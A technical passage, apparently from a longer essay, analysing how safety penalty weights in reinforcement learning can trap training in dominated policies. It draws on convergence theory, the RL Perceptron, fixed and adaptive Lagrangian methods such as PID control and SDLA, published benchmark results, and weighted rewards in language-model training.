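The larger weight works better if q starts high enough. From q = 0.3, the robot becomes careful more than five times sooner at λ = 5 than at λ = 1, because p barely falls and the robot learns more from each entry. The two weights take about equally long from q = 0.1. As the starting q drops below that, the robot soon has little hope of becoming careful at λ = 5.

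Any weight λ between 0.5 and 2.5 avoids the fall, because Careful then beats Fast and Fast beats Stay. A designer who wants to end at λ = 5 could start at λ = 1 and raise the weight once q is above 5/9. The fall gets deeper as the weight increases beyond 2.5. Starting from q = 0.05, p falls as low as 0.23 at λ = 3, 0.00013 at λ = 5, and about 2 in ten million at λ = 10.

### Training on samples

In practice, training estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. At p = 0.00013, the robot enters about once in 7,600 episodes, so nearly nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain no entry. Every episode in such a batch has a return of 0, so the basic policy-gradient estimate is exactly zero and the policy doesn't change.

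A baseline can make this worse. If the algorithm subtracts an average of recent returns, and earlier collisions still keep that average slightly negative, Stay's return of 0 is above average, so the update lowers p further.

Starting from q = 0.02, exact training would lower p until the robot entered only once in about 140 billion episodes. That is more episodes than any practical run would include, so training would effectively end at Stay, which Careful dominates.

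The designer's logs would look like successful convergence. When training starts at q = 0.05, the safety cost falls from 1.9 to almost 0, the task return falls from 4.95 to almost 0, and both curves then flatten. The designer could not tell from the logs whether the agent had reached a plateau, a local optimum, or a real trade-off between safety and return.

### What the theory guarantees

The same three factors that slow the robot down appear in the general theory. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, consider softmax policies with a separate parameter for each action in each state, and give the gradient as

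∂J/∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the discounted frequency of visits to the state, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. For careful action in the workshop at λ = 5, the robot goes inside with probability p and acts carefully with probability q, and the advantage is 8 − (18q − 10) = 18(1 − q). The product of these three terms is the slope 18pq(1 − q) used above. An action can be far better than the alternatives and still have almost no gradient if the agent seldom reaches the state or seldom tries the action.

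Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that training with exact gradients converges to the best possible value in every state. Their theorem requires a small enough step size and a positive probability of starting an episode in each state. They leave open whether the second condition is necessary, but note that it might be, since d(s) effectively multiplies the learning rate for state s.

Workshop episodes always begin at the door, so the theorem does not cover them, although gradient flow happens to succeed there anyway. Starting one episode in ten inside would help a great deal, because the robot would practise care at at least a tenth of the full rate, however rarely it chose to enter. From q = 0.05 it would reach 5/9 within a time of 14.3, and p would never fall below 0.007. Agarwal and colleagues note that, more generally, it can help to train from a different set of start states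 than the one the designer cares about.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, show that training without such coverage can have suboptimal local optima, whereas earlier work had shown only very small gradients. In their example, the agent always starts at the left end of a row of states, where it incurs a cost of 1 per period. The cost is 2 in the middle states and 0 at the right end. An agent that stays at the left end never visits the other states, and moving right raises its cost at first.

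Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, only one of which leads towards the reward. If the agent takes that action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient for a long chain has a length of at most (1/3)^(H/4), which is below 10^(−71) for H = 600. They add that an agent exploring such a chain at random would almost never reach the reward, so a gradient estimated from samples would be 0.

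### How slow convergence can be

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, work out the speed for problems with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1. With exact gradients and a step size of 2/5, the shortfall from the best reward after t updates is at most

5/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is 0.1, the bound drops below 0.01 after 50,000 updates, and if c is 0.001, after 500 million. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for K actions has a c of at least 1/K, so it never suffers a fall like the robot's.

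*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports an example of how much the starting probabilities matter, using three actions that give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training quickly reaches the best action if the probabilities start at (0.05, 0.01, 0.94). If they start at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), training moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

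The difference follows from the gradient formula. At the bad start the average reward is 0.149, so the best and second-best actions have large advantages of 0.851 and 0.751. Multiplying these by the actions' probabilities gives growth rates of 0.0085 for the best action's parameter and 0.038 for the second-best's. The second-best action's parameter grows more than four times as fast because the agent takes that action more often. By the time the agent has stopped taking the worst action, it very rarely takes the best one, which is now only 0.1 better than what it already does.

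Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. Actions worse than the agent's usual one lower the average, which gives the usual action a positive advantage and makes it even more common. In the workshop, fast entries lower the average in this way and make the agent choose Stay more often.

Their remedy multiplies each action's contribution to the update by a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on the action's advantage times its surprisal, −log π(a), which is large for rare actions. In the limiting version, the update ignores every action with a negative advantage. The workshop robot would then no longer learn directly from the bad outcomes of entering. It would still learn that staying is better than average, but this changes little while p is small, because staying is already so common. If we apply the limiting version with each state still weighted by its visits, and start at p = 0.5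 and q = 0.05, p falls only to about 0.12 instead of 0.00013.

Mei and Osband prove that their method converges to the best policy when each state has its own parameters. They also give an exact counterexample in which states share parameters and the method can stop at a suboptimal policy. Such failures may be rare in practice, because in tests on images of handwritten digits, a neural network with shared parameters still recovered from bad starts faster with their method than with the ordinary gradient.

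Good coverage and a neutral start do not guarantee reasonable speed either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct environments with at most three actions per state in which every state is equally likely as a start, every action is equally likely at first, and the gradients are exact. Training still needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

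updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. In this formula |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The theorem holds for discount factors above 0.96, sufficiently many states, and step sizes below (1 − γ)²/5.

The delay comes from a chain in which the agent has to learn some states before others. Ignoring constants, the number of updates each main state needs is at least the number needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the state two places later needs at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that needs at least about 5.6 million. The workshop has a shorter chain of this kind, because whether entering is worthwhile depends on what the robot has already learned inside. Li and colleagues built their chain to be as hard as possible,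 so their result proves that such delays can occur but gives little evidence of how common they are.

The guarantees weaken further when states or actions share parameters, as they do in neural networks. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a counterexample with one state and three actions whose probabilities depend on shared features. From some starting points, training with exact gradients never converges to the best action, whatever the constant learning rate.

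### Committing to early actions

Natural policy gradient removes the factors that shrink the gradient by moving each parameter in proportion to the action's advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, its convergence time does not depend on the number of states or on where episodes begin. In the workshop, starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, p would fall only to about 0.27 with this method.

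This benefit disappears when the agent learns from samples, because an agent that doesn't enter can't measure the advantage of careful action inside. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove a stronger negative result for problems with one state and positive rewards. When the agent estimates rewards from its own actions, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on any given action, however poor. They attribute this to a "vicious circle" in which the agent samples an action, makes it more likely, and so samples it again.

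Mei and colleagues define the *committal rate* to measure how quickly an agent commits to an action it keeps sampling. Suppose the agent sampled the same action at every update. The probability of it choosing any other action would shrink, and the committal rate is the largest power κ for which that probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of updates. For the ordinary softmax policy gradient, κ is 1. For natural policy gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially, so κ is infinite. Mei and colleagues prove that if κ is above 1 for any suboptimal action, the agent cannot be certain of finding the best one.

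Simple arithmetic shows why 1 is the boundary. If an agent's chance of trying something else at update t is 1/(t + 1), the chance that it has never done so after t updates is also 1/(t + 1), which goes to 0. If the chance at update t is instead e^(−t), the agent has about a 50% chance of never trying anything else, so it can lock itself into its first few choices.

TRPO and PPO, two of the most widely used algorithms, are closely related to natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues argue that this explains why the same program can succeed with one seed and fail with another. They also prove that the best of several independent runs is likely to succeed, and that the number of runs needed for a failure probability of δ grows only like log(1/δ). However, their theorem covers the method without the additions used in practice, such as PPO's limit on the size of each update, and they leave open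 what those additions do.

The choice of baseline also affects what the agent learns. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung et al., 2020) finds that, even when two baselines give equally noisy gradient estimates, a low one makes the agent repeat its early actions and a high one makes it less likely to repeat them. In the workshop at λ = 5, early collisions push the average return below 0. If the agent uses this average as its baseline, every episode it spends at the door scores above the baseline, so training reinforces staying there.

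The ordinary softmax gradient has better guarantees, at least in problems with one state. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that training on samples converges to the best action at suitable constant learning rates. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to every constant learning rate, with probability 1. So a sampled run that sits near a poor action is not necessarily stuck forever, but these theorems give no useful bound on how long it may stay there. They also concern problems where the agent can try any action immediately, whereas the workshop robot has to enter the workshop before it can practise care.

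### The RL Perceptron

A penalty can also prevent learning when the agent has no option to stay away. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent simple enough for a few equations to describe how it learns on average.

In each episode the agent makes T decisions, each between two actions. Before each decision it receives a list of D random numbers x, and it chooses according to the sign of a weighted sum of them. A fixed "teacher" with its own weights determines the correct action in the same way. The agent never sees the correct actions. In the version that matters here, it receives a reward if all T decisions are right and a penalty otherwise. After each episode its weights w change by

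w ← w + (η/(T√D)) · Σ_t y_t x_t G

where y_t is the action it took, +1 or −1, and G is the reward or minus the penalty. Success therefore pushes the agent towards repeating its decisions, and failure pushes it away from all of them, including the correct ones.

When D is large, random fluctuations average out. If the length of the weight vector is also held fixed, a single number describes the agent: the overlap ρ, which is the cosine of the angle between its weights and the teacher's. It is about 0 at a random start and 1 for a perfect agent. The probability that one decision is right is

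P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

and the probability that a whole episode succeeds is P^T. Write η₁ and η₂ for the learning rate times the reward and times the penalty. With the weights scaled to a standard length and the terms regrouped, the equation of Patel and colleagues is

dρ/dt = ((η₁ + η₂)/√(2π)) · (1 − ρ²) P^(T−1) − (ρ/(2T)) · [η₁² P^T + η₂² (1 − P^T)]

The first term is the useful part of learning, and it contains P^(T−1) because a single decision changes the outcome only if the other T − 1 are right. The second term is the harm done by noise. Each update moves the weights partly in random directions, by an amount that depends on η₁ after a success and η₂ after a failure, and this pushes the overlap back towards 0.

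A penalty increases both terms. At ρ = 0 the noise term is zero, so a penalty speeds up the very start of learning. But an untrained agent with T = 13 succeeds in only one episode in 8,192, so nearly every update comes from a penalty. These updates give almost no information about which decisions were wrong, and their noise grows with the square of η₂.

### Two end states

For some penalties the equation has two stable end states, one good and one bad, with an unstable point between them. Patel and colleagues call this range of penalties "hybrid-hard" and find that an agent with random initial weights very probably ends in the bad state. Solving the equation for T = 13 and η₁ = 1 gives two stable states when η₂ is between about 0.25 and 0.74. Below that range only a good state exists, and above it only a bad one.

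At η₂ = 0.5, for example, an agent in the bad state gets 50.6% of its decisions right, hardly better than guessing, and succeeds in about one episode in 7,000. In the good state it gets 90% right and succeeds in 25% of episodes. To reach the good state, it must start by getting about 71% of its decisions right. Without any penalty, an agent with random initial weights ends up succeeding in 28% of episodes.

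Let the task return J_R be the probability of success and the safety cost J_C the probability of failure. At η₂ = 0.5, the bad state has (J_R, J_C) scores of about (0.0001, 0.9999) and the good state has (0.25, 0.75). The agent in the bad state succeeds less often and therefore incurs the penalty more often, so the good state strictly dominates the bad one. The agent that trained without a penalty dominates both.

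No trade-off between the scores can excuse the bad state, because J_C = 1 − J_R. With λ = η₂/η₁, the penalized objective is

L_λ = (1 + λ)P^T − λ

and the same policy maximizes it at every weight. A perfect optimizer would be indifferent to the size of the penalty. All of the penalty's effect comes from the way the agent learns.

Longer episodes make the problem much worse. Patel and colleagues map the hybrid-hard range for episodes of 13 and 8 decisions and find it far smaller for 8. For η₁ = 1, their equation gives two stable states at T = 8 only when η₂ is between about 1.03 and 1.15. The penalty can therefore be about four times as large as at T = 13 before the bad state appears. At T = 8, a beginner succeeds in one episode in 256, so it gets useful information 32 times as often as at T = 13. With short enough episodes the range disappears, although the single end state may still be poor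 if the penalty is large.

Learning also slows just below the threshold, where only the good state exists. For T = 13, learning is slowest near ρ = 0.15. At η₂ = 0.24, the overlap grows about 14 times more slowly there than without a penalty, because the two terms nearly cancel. Patel and colleagues measured the time to reach 99% of the final overlap for T = 13 and T = 20. Small penalties shortened it slightly, but as the penalty approached the threshold, the time grew as a power of the remaining distance. A designer who raises the penalty because a small one sped up training can therefore lose that benefit well before training fails.

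The two end states also occur when the length of the weight vector is not fixed. When Patel and colleagues let the length vary, with T = 8 and η₁ = 1, agents learned the task perfectly at η₂ = 0. At η₂ = 0.045 the outcome depended on the starting overlap, and at η₂ = 0.05 every agent ended in a poor state. These thresholds are far lower than those for weights of fixed length, so the exact numbers should not be applied to other systems.

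The update rule also replaces the true gradient of the policy with a simpler expression, because an agent that always follows the sign of a sum has no usable gradient. As a check, Patel and colleagues simulated the exact REINFORCE update with a slightly random policy and episodes of 10 decisions. Larger penalties again sped up early learning, but above some level learning failed altogether.

A more serious limitation is that the agent's actions do not affect what it observes next. It faces T fresh decisions in every episode whatever it does, so unlike the workshop robot, it cannot avoid the situations it needs to practise in. The model shows that noise from penalties alone can prevent learning, but not how this noise would combine with a loss of practice. Patel and colleagues also trained agents on the video games Bossfight and Pong, but with no penalty for failure, so those experiments test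 other predictions of the model, not the two end states.

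## Fixed and adaptive penalty weights in simulated environments

An experiment can reveal dominated policies only if it records task return and safety cost separately for agents trained in different ways. Several published experiments come close enough to meeting this condition that we can check them for dominated policies, though most had a different purpose.

### Side effects in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of game-like environments for studying side effects, meaning damage to things unrelated to the agent's task. Its levels are grids where patterns of cells live, die and spread by fixed rules. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on three SafeLife tasks with a range of penalties for side effects.

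In the first task, pattern creation, the agent has to fill marked squares with living cells while green patterns stand in its way. A combined score rates the trained agents:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Here length is the number of steps in the episode. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every agent in the sweep scored below 0. The agents could get moderately high reward or few side effects, but not both.

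The idle agent dominates only agents that earned no reward, so an agent can have a negative score without being dominated by it. For example, an agent with a reward of 0.6, side effects of 0.3 and a length of 1,000 scores −15, but it has earned more than the idle agent and the two are incomparable. The score reflects only one exchange rate, about 2.7 units of reward per unit of side effects.

The discount factor further complicates the comparison because an agent can do well on its training objective by making and then destroying patterns, even if an idle agent would dominate it on undiscounted totals. Agents in this task usually destroyed their own patterns by accident some time after making them. Weights & Biases kept γ at 0.97 so that exploring agents would still gain something from creating a pattern. If a pattern is worth 1 and the agent loses it 20 steps later, the discounted gain is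 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46, while the undiscounted gain is 0.

The second task, pattern removal, is easier, and most agents earned high rewards and positive scores. Small penalty weights all gave similar results. Above a weight of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly. Side effects fell to nearly zero only at slightly higher weights, so performance and safety were both poor in between.

The sudden change could be an ordinary jump between two corners of the Pareto front, but such a jump cannot explain the agents in between. An agent is dominated if it performs worse than one trained at a smaller weight and has at least as many side effects. Weights & Biases does not mention dominance, but its description of the sweep implies that these agents are dominated, unless the pattern is noise between runs. The text does not give the number of seeds. A policy that maximizes the penalized reward at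 a positive weight is never dominated, so training must have failed to reach the maximum at those weights.

The agents at the largest penalty weights are harder to judge. They had almost no side effects and almost no reward, and no other agent in the sweep dominates them. A policy that removed a single pattern and disturbed nothing else would dominate an idle one. I expect such a policy exists in most levels, but the sweep didn't produce one.

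In the third task, navigation, the agent only has to reach an exit. It can walk through green patterns, which are fragile, or yellow ones, where new random patterns soon cover any damage. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but they remained substantial at every weight. No agent reliably learned to prefer yellow to green, and changing the discount factor made little difference. If an equally good route through the yellow region exists, it dominates the policies the agents learned, and changing the penalty weight did not help them find it.

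### A penalty for a simulated drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied a safety filter, a program that checks each action a controller chooses and replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. For comparison, they trained controllers without the filter, subtracting a fixed penalty β from the reward at every step that broke a limit.

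The task was to fly a simulated drone around a figure of eight in five seconds. The drone earned a reward of up to 1 per step for staying on the path, for a maximum of 250. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly was unsafe. The averages over five seeds were as follows.

| β | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
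|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |

Training did not converge at penalties above 1.

β = 0.1 dominates all the other weights on return with the filter and violations in training. But neither measure describes the finished policy acting alone, because the filter changes the policy's actions and the violations happened while the agent was still learning. The return without the filter is the better measure of task return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also report that, without the filter, larger penalties led to fewer violations in the final tests. On return and final-test violations without the filter, β = 0.01 dominates β = 0, while β = 1 has less return but fewer violations than β = 0.1, so β = 0.1 no longer dominates it.

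Without the filter, the return of the agent trained with no penalty was 7 lower than that of the agent trained at β = 0.01. This is unexpected, because the agent with no penalty was trained only to maximize return. A small penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, but the evidence is weak because returns had a standard deviation of 10 to 14 across seeds and starting positions.

When training controllers *with* the filter, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead penalized the size of each correction. At a weight of 1, the agent earned 214.1 with the filter but could barely fly without it, earning only 31.2. At a weight of 10, it earned 210.7 with or without the filter.

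### Why an adaptive weight overshoots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update for the penalty weight λ is integral control. The update raises λ while the cost exceeds its limit and lowers it otherwise. The weight is therefore a running total of past violations, so it responds late.

A robot that chooses only its speed v shows the effect. Its reward is J_R = 2v − 0.1v² and its safety cost is J_C = v, with a cost limit of 1. The best speed within the limit is 1, and it maximizes the penalized objective J_R − λJ_C when the penalty weight λ is 1.8. During training, v changes at a rate of 2 − 0.2v − λ, the slope of the penalized objective, and λ changes at a rate of 0.25(v − 1) without going below 0. Both v and λ start at 0.

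The speed keeps rising past 1 because λ is still 0. When the cost peaks at 3.7, λ has reached only 1.3. The robot then slows down, but λ keeps growing until the cost falls back to its limit of 1. At that point λ peaks at 2.75, which is far too high, so the speed falls to 0 and the robot stands still until λ drops below 2.

While the robot is moving and λ is positive, the excess cost e = v − 1 follows the equation of a weight on a spring:

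d²e/dt² + 0.2 de/dt + 0.25e = 0

The cost oscillates whenever the step size for the penalty weight λ is more than a quarter of the square of the damping coefficient, which comes from the curvature of the task return. Here the damping coefficient is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.01, and the step size of 0.25 is well above it. Lowering the step size to 0.01 removes the oscillation, but λ then responds so slowly that the cost climbs to 7.6 before it starts to fall.

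Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the weight:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C′))

I is the running total of J_C − d, kept at or above 0, and J_C′ is the previous measurement of the cost. The plain adaptive method has only the K_I term. The first term, proportional control, responds immediately to the current violation and works like added friction. If the robot keeps its step size of 0.25 and K_P is 0.8, the friction rises from 0.2 to 1, and the cost peaks at 2.3, then settles at 1 without falling below it.

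The third term, derivative control, responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still within the limit. In the example, setting K_D = 1 without the proportional term halves the speed of the initial rise and lowers the peak from 3.7 to 3.1. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control can be unstable. They count only increases in cost, so the term never resists a decrease.

### Results with PID control

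Engineers call the combination of all three terms PID control. Stooke and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals or buttons and incur a cost when they touch hazards. With the plain multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most environments.

A larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but it also lowered the return. For a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, K_I = 0.1 removed the oscillations by swinging λ between extremes, so the agent spent many updates learning almost entirely from reward or almost entirely from cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high.

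Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against the total amount by which costs exceeded the limit during training, averaging four runs per setting. Proportional control reached combinations of high return and few violations that no setting of the plain multiplier reached, which they describe as an expanded Pareto front. Because the plot counts violations over the whole training run, two runs could end with the same policy but have very different totals. The plot is therefore good evidence that PID control makes training safer, but it shows little about whether the finished policies dominate one another.

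Each controller gain K, like the penalty weight λ, has to grow in proportion to the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. With this change, training in one environment was nearly identical when rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

### Learned weights compared with fixed ones

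In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a square with five obstacles. The agent had to avoid each obstacle with probability 0.999, and each obstacle had its own adaptive penalty weight. After 40,000 updates, the weights ranged from 1.128 for a round obstacle in the middle to 2.835 for a rectangle near the goal. The weights reflected how much each obstacle limited the reward. Removing the rectangle and retraining improved the reward most, and removing the round obstacle improved it least.

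They then retrained the agent with one fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128 it was not safe enough, and with 2.835 it was safe but earned less reward than the agent with adaptive weights. This does not show that the adaptive agent dominates the second one, because the second may have been safer than required. The adaptive agent also had five separate weights instead of one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of adapting the weights from the effect of having five of them. Fixing all five at their learned values would have done so.

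In the adaptive run, reward and safety rose together until the agent reached the required safety level, after which reward rose while safety held steady. Later policies therefore dominated earlier ones on average, and stopping training as soon as the agent reached that level would have left it with a dominated policy.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) compares learned and fixed weights on a simulated nuclear reactor. The agent must adjust the plant's output to follow power demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. Each limit has its own weight, which starts at 0 and can only rise. Sun and colleagues chose this rule to prevent oscillation, and it also gives the agent time to learn the task before the penalty becomes large.

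| Weight | Combined score | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | −1600 | 37.0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | −746 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | −262 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | −258 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | −273 | 0.49% |
| Learned | −252 | 0.15% |

The combined score is the task reward minus 1 for each violated limit at each step, so the table does not give the task return directly, but we can sometimes infer enough about it to compare two agents. We assume that the score is a plain total over the 2,250 steps of an episode. The agent at 0.2 spent about 200 more steps in violation than the agent at 0.4, which accounts for at most about 400 points even if it always violated both limits at once. Its score was 488 points lower, so it must also have followed demand less well. On these figures the agent at 0.4 dominates it, so training at 0.2 missed a better policy.

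The same arithmetic is inconclusive for the learned weights, because they lead the fixed weight of 0.4 by less than 7 points and fewer violations could explain that whole gap. Sun and colleagues also report one figure per method with no spread across seeds, so the small differences in the last four rows may be noise.

### Structural dual adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different defect of the multiplier. For a fixed policy with cost c, the weight λ that minimizes λ(d − c) is 0 if c is below the limit d, and the largest permitted weight if c is above it. Programs change λ in small steps to avoid this abrupt switching, but this delays its adjustment.

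Their method, SDLA, solves a smoother problem from scratch in each round. Between 0 and the maximum, the solution satisfies

λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

where β now sets how strongly the weight responds. The term m(λ) is a second average of the cost over the same episodes, one that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return. If every episode has the same cost, m(λ) equals c and λ = β(2c − d). With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the weight is 0 up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20, and 2.5 at the limit. The penalty thus begins well before the agent breaks the limit.

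Yu and colleagues tested SDLA on five simulated robots with speed limits, using five seeds. It made training much safer, reducing the share of updates at which the cost exceeded the limit from 38.7% with the plain multiplier to 6.7% for a four-legged robot, and from 41.7% to 13.0% for a two-legged one. But the penalty weight moved about ten times as much per update as it did with the plain multiplier.

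Those figures come from agents trained with PPO, whose finished policies differed less. By average score, SDLA dominated the plain multiplier on only one of the five robots, a swimmer, which had a return of 115.8 at a cost of 20.4 with SDLA and 64.7 at a cost of 28.0 with the plain multiplier. On each of the other four, one method had a higher return and the other had a lower cost. With SAC, an algorithm that also learns from stored experience, SDLA dominated the plain multiplier on all five robots. The four-legged robot, for example, had a return of 2,317 at a cost of 14.6 with SDLA and 1,870 at a cost of 42.5 with the plain multiplier.

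Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, in which the agent sees first-person images. Three of its eighteen settings show how much the results vary. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost.

| Method | Armament Burden, level 2 (limit 50) | Remedy Rush, level 2 (limit 5) | Precipice Plunge, level 1 (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.24, 99.59 | 61.94, 62.22 | 243.42, 475.62 |
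| Fixed penalty | 7.59, 6.20 | 0.01, 0.03 | 237.72, 0.69 |
| Plain multiplier | 4.50, 53.50 | 28.75, 5.72 | 147.24, 44.96 |
| PID multiplier | 5.50, 50.30 | 32.92, 5.15 | 231.53, 43.91 |
| SDLA | 14.22, 19.01 | 44.02, 4.67 | 243.30, 43.09 |

In Armament Burden, the fixed penalty dominates the plain multiplier, the PID multiplier and the agent with no penalty. In Precipice Plunge, it again dominates both multipliers. The PID agent stayed within its limit of 50, but the agent with the fixed penalty also stayed within that limit and earned more reward, so the PID agent had not found the best policy its limit allowed.

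In Remedy Rush, the fixed penalty produced an agent that did almost nothing. No other method in the table dominates it, because none has a cost as low as its 0.03. But the SDLA agent's reward is 44.01 higher and its cost is 4.64 higher, so it would score better on the penalized objective at any weight below about 9.5. Unless the fixed weight was larger than that, doing almost nothing was not the best policy even for the agent's own objective. People who played the same setting averaged a reward of 34.72 at a cost of 1.22, so the task can be done without much harm.

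Yu and colleagues do not discuss dominance, but I counted it from their averages for all 18 settings. The PID multiplier dominates the plain one in 16, which is better evidence than the original plot that PID control leads to better finished policies. SDLA dominates the PID multiplier in 17, but I would put less weight on this count because Yu and colleagues ran SDLA themselves, five times per setting, and took the other results from archived runs, three per method in the learning curves they show. SDLA also earned more reward than the agent with no penalty at all three levels of Armament Burden, and more than twice as much at the first two. This may be because a better rule for λ helped the agent learn, or because the new runs differed from the archived ones in some other way.

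### Whether adaptation prevents dominated results

Overshoot matters most when an agent can withdraw from its task. The robot that chose its speed recovered soon after λ fell, but the workshop robot would recover more slowly because it can learn to be careful only by entering the workshop. Suppose λ has overshot to 5 and the chance of entering, p, has dropped to 0.00013. If the cost limit is above 0, the cost is now within it, so λ falls and entering becomes worthwhile again. But the slope is so small that, even with λ back at 0, exact training with a step size of 0.1 needs about 8,700 updates to bring p back to one half. If the limit is 0, or if the update rule only allows increases, λ does not come back down.

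A penalty on the *excess* cost avoids this particular fall. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, use a fixed penalty of this kind, which in the present notation is

J_R − κ max(0, J_C − d)

The penalized problem has the same solution as the problem with a cost limit if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Zhang and colleagues could not compute that multiplier, so they set κ = 5 in all their experiments. In the workshop with a limit of 1, any κ above 0.5 selects the best policy within the limit, which scores (8.5, 1). Exact training with small steps also never pushes p below one quarter, because below that point the cost is under 1 and there is no penalty. The benefit shrinks as the limit approaches 0. Zhang and colleagues observe that with limits close to 0, agents often either stop improving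 or break the limit.

The convergence theorems for adaptive weights do not rule out dominated results either. Paternain and colleagues assume that any local maximum the learning algorithm reaches is within some amount β of the best possible penalized objective, and their guarantee is weaker by β. They call the assumption reasonable because these algorithms do well in practice. In the workshop at λ = 5, staying outside scores 8 less than the best policy, so β would have to be at least 8, which is nearly all of the available return.

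Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA converges when each state has its own action probabilities, every state can begin an episode, and the penalty weight does not respond too strongly to the policy. The theorem does not cover neural networks, and it requires a bonus for randomness. With such a bonus, even a policy that perfectly maximizes the objective can be dominated.

For the agent with two indistinguishable decisions, a cost limit can either remove a trap or preserve it. Always taking action b gives a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while always taking action a gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 0. If the limit is 0.5, an agent that always takes b exceeds it, so the penalty weight λ rises. Once λ passes 3, the trap disappears and training reaches (8, 0). If the limit is 2, the agent is already within it, so λ falls to 0 and stays there, and the agent keeps taking b.

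## Weighted rewards and penalties in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt, and its action is the whole answer, which it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train a model on several rewards, a program samples multiple answers to each prompt, and separate rules or classifiers score each answer for correctness, brevity, politeness and so on. The program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results into a total s, and makes answers with above-average totals more likely. GRPO, a common method of this kind, subtracts the average total for the prompt from each answer's total and divides the result by the standard deviation of those totals. A penalty is a score with a negative weight, so the penalized objective L_λ is the case with one reward and one penalty.

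Some scores are much easier to raise than others. A model quickly learns to write shorter answers but takes longer to learn to get more of them right. If shorter answers are more often wrong, training can raise the total score by shortening answers while accuracy falls. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*.

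### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang analyse an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηs), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If E is the average over the model's answers before the update, the average of a score r_m after it is

E[r_m e^(ηs)] / E[e^(ηs)]

For small η, e^(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, so the score changes by about

η(E[r_m s] − E[r_m]E[s]) = η Cov(r_m, s)

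averaged over prompts. To first order, a score therefore rises if the answers with higher totals also tend to have higher values of that score. Only the answers that the model currently gives count, so the covariance can change sign as training goes on.

With a penalty, s = r − λc, and the law gives a condition for each score. The task return rises if Var(r) > λCov(r, c), and the safety cost falls if λVar(c) > Cov(r, c). When reward and cost tend to rise together, both scores improve only if

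Cov(r, c)/Var(c) < λ < Var(r)/Cov(r, c)

If we treat each episode as a single action, this range is 2.40 to 2.56 for the workshop robot that enters half the time and is careful in 5% of its entries. The first update lowers the task return at λ = 5 and raises the safety cost at λ = 1.

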